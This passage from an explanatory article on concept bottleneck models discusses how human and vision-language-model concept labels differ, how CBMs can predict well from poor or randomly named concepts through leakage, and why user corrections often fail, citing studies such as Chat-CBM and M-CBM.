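Discounting helped Park's model because it can compare answers. Suppose 99% of one bird type and 1% of another have a black crown. If the model treats the answer "no black crown" as certain, the odds between the two types change by a factor of 99. If it allows for 20% wrong answers, they change by a factor of about 4, so if that answer is wrong, a few answers about the throat and belly can outweigh it. The CBM with yes-or-no concepts has no links between concepts, so it can't make this comparison. It receives 0.8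 instead of 1 for every "present", which weakens the right answers along with the wrong ones.

These errors are again random, and the defence depends on that. A person who mistakes a bird on a lake for a duck may enter webbed feet, a flat bill and a duck-like shape. Those answers are consistent with one another, so comparing them would make the model more confident in the mistake. Park's simulation also supplied the exact error rate, which nobody would know for a real user.

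### Labels from vision-language models

Many recent CBMs do not use human concept labels. KnoBo's labels came from a language model reading radiology reports, and other models get theirs from vision-language models, which process images and text together. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three vision-language models with the human labels in existing datasets. The three were CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase; Grounding DINO, which searches an image for whatever a phrase describes; and LLaVA, which answers questions about an image.

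They measured precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds), and averaged both over the concepts. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Labelling model | Simple 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

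None of the three models was best on every set of images. All three did worst on the simple shapes, even though people can label these easily. Debole and colleagues suspect this is because the computer-generated pictures were too unlike the models' training images. They used fairly small models to limit costs, so larger ones may agree with people more often.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports a test of a larger model, GPT-4.1, on 293 of the original CUB attributes. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 65.9% of the time when given 25 photographs in a grid, and 69.5% when also given examples of the attribute. Showing it one photograph at a time raised agreement to 74.0% but required 25 times as many requests. Some of the disagreements come from crowdworkers' mistakes in the human labels.

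The circumstances in which a labelling model errs matter more than its error rate. Debole and colleagues warn that vision-language models can themselves rely on shortcuts. If a labelling model marks webbed feet as present because the image contains a lake, a CBM trained on its labels learns the same background-dependent error.

### Good labels from poor concepts

As with reasoning shortcuts, a model can still predict the right final label from poor concepts. Debole and colleagues trained a label-free CBM, which is trained to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores, to predict whether a scene contains a red pill-shaped object. Its F1 score for the label was 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on true concepts. When the models ranked images by how clearly they show each concept, the label-free CBM scored 0.31 and the other CBM 0.99. On the celebrity faces, the label-free CBM scored 0.99 for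 the label and 0.41 for the ranking. Random scores should give about 0.5 on the ranking measure, so values this low are odd, and the comparison between models is more reliable than the exact numbers.

A model can do this because f needs a code that separates the classes, whether or not the code is true. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* used ChatGPT to list the CUB attributes of each species. The lists were only 21.8% similar to the human ones, but a CBM trained on them reached 68.5% task accuracy, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human labels. Each species had one fixed list, so even a wrong list could identify it.

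A birdwatcher's truthful correction may push the prediction towards another species if it contradicts the concepts listed for the bird's own species. This can happen when a birdwatcher reports brown wings on a female whose species is labelled as having black wings.

### Bottlenecks of random words

If any code works, the concept names should hardly matter. De Santis and colleagues tested this in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, using an existing method called VLG-CBM. In this method, a language model lists concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO then looks for each concept only in images of the classes it was listed for. The researchers replaced the concept names with "bird" plus a random word, such as "bird pizza", and trained the model on CUB as before.

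The bottleneck model used only one or two concepts per prediction but was nearly as accurate as the original network without a bottleneck, which reached 76.7%. This is possible because the concept labels can be tied to the class. If Grounding DINO marks "bird pizza" only in photographs of one species, then learning to detect "bird pizza" is almost the same as learning to detect the species. These errors are also structured, but they correlate with the class instead of the background.

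When the researchers used Grounding DINO to check every image for every concept, accuracy fell sharply with both real and random concept names. Accuracy was slightly higher with real names than with random ones when the model could use only a few concepts per prediction.

Their method, M-CBM, finds concepts inside a trained network and uses GPT-4.1 to name and label them without regard to class. Real names clearly outperformed random words with three to five concepts per prediction, but the advantage mostly disappeared with ten or more.

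The remaining success of random words comes from leakage through the named concepts themselves. Each bottleneck unit is a mixture of the network's internal features, whatever its name. Studies cited in the paper found that a linear f can roughly reconstruct the features from these mixtures when there are at least half as many concepts as features. M-CBM met this condition on CUB, with 278 concepts and 512 features. If those features encode water, f can recover that information from units that are all named after bird parts. Limiting each prediction to a few concepts reduces this leakage but does not remove it.

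### Why corrections often fail in these models

*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why people seldom succeed in correcting a CBM built on CLIP scores. Such a model may use hundreds or thousands of concepts, and CLIP gives nearly all of them a noticeable score, including many that are not in the image, so a user cannot easily find the few that matter.

Even a user who finds the right concept has to enter a similarity score instead of a yes or no. Koh and colleagues had a similar problem with logits, but they had trained their detectors on yes-or-no labels.

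Park tested this on CIFAR-10. Correcting 10 of a label-free CBM's 143 concepts lowered its accuracy from 86.7% to 85.1%, and correcting 50 lowered it to 77.8%. The same 50 corrections raised the accuracy of a CBM with yes-or-no concepts from 86.8% to 89.3%. The "true" values were themselves labels from CLIP, so the test shows that the label-free model responds badly to yes-or-no corrections, but not what corrections from a person would do.

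He et al. replace f with a language model that reads the names of the detected concepts and a few worked examples, then chooses among the most likely classes. The user corrects it in ordinary sentences. In one example, the model mistook a crested auklet, a seabird, for a rhinoceros auklet, but changed its answer when the user wrote that the eye was white and the bill orange-red. The user could also mention a crest of feathers that was not on the concept list. Telling the model to ignore a concept effectively removes that concept for a single conversation.

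On datasets without concept labels, this model needed at most five edits to overtake ordinary CBMs trained on far more examples. But the "user" was a second language model that was given the correct class and selected which concepts to emphasise, remove or add, so it could steer the prediction towards that class whether or not its edits described the image. The test shows that sentences can change this kind of model's predictions where changed scores could not, but it doesn't show how much a person would improve them by describing only what they see.
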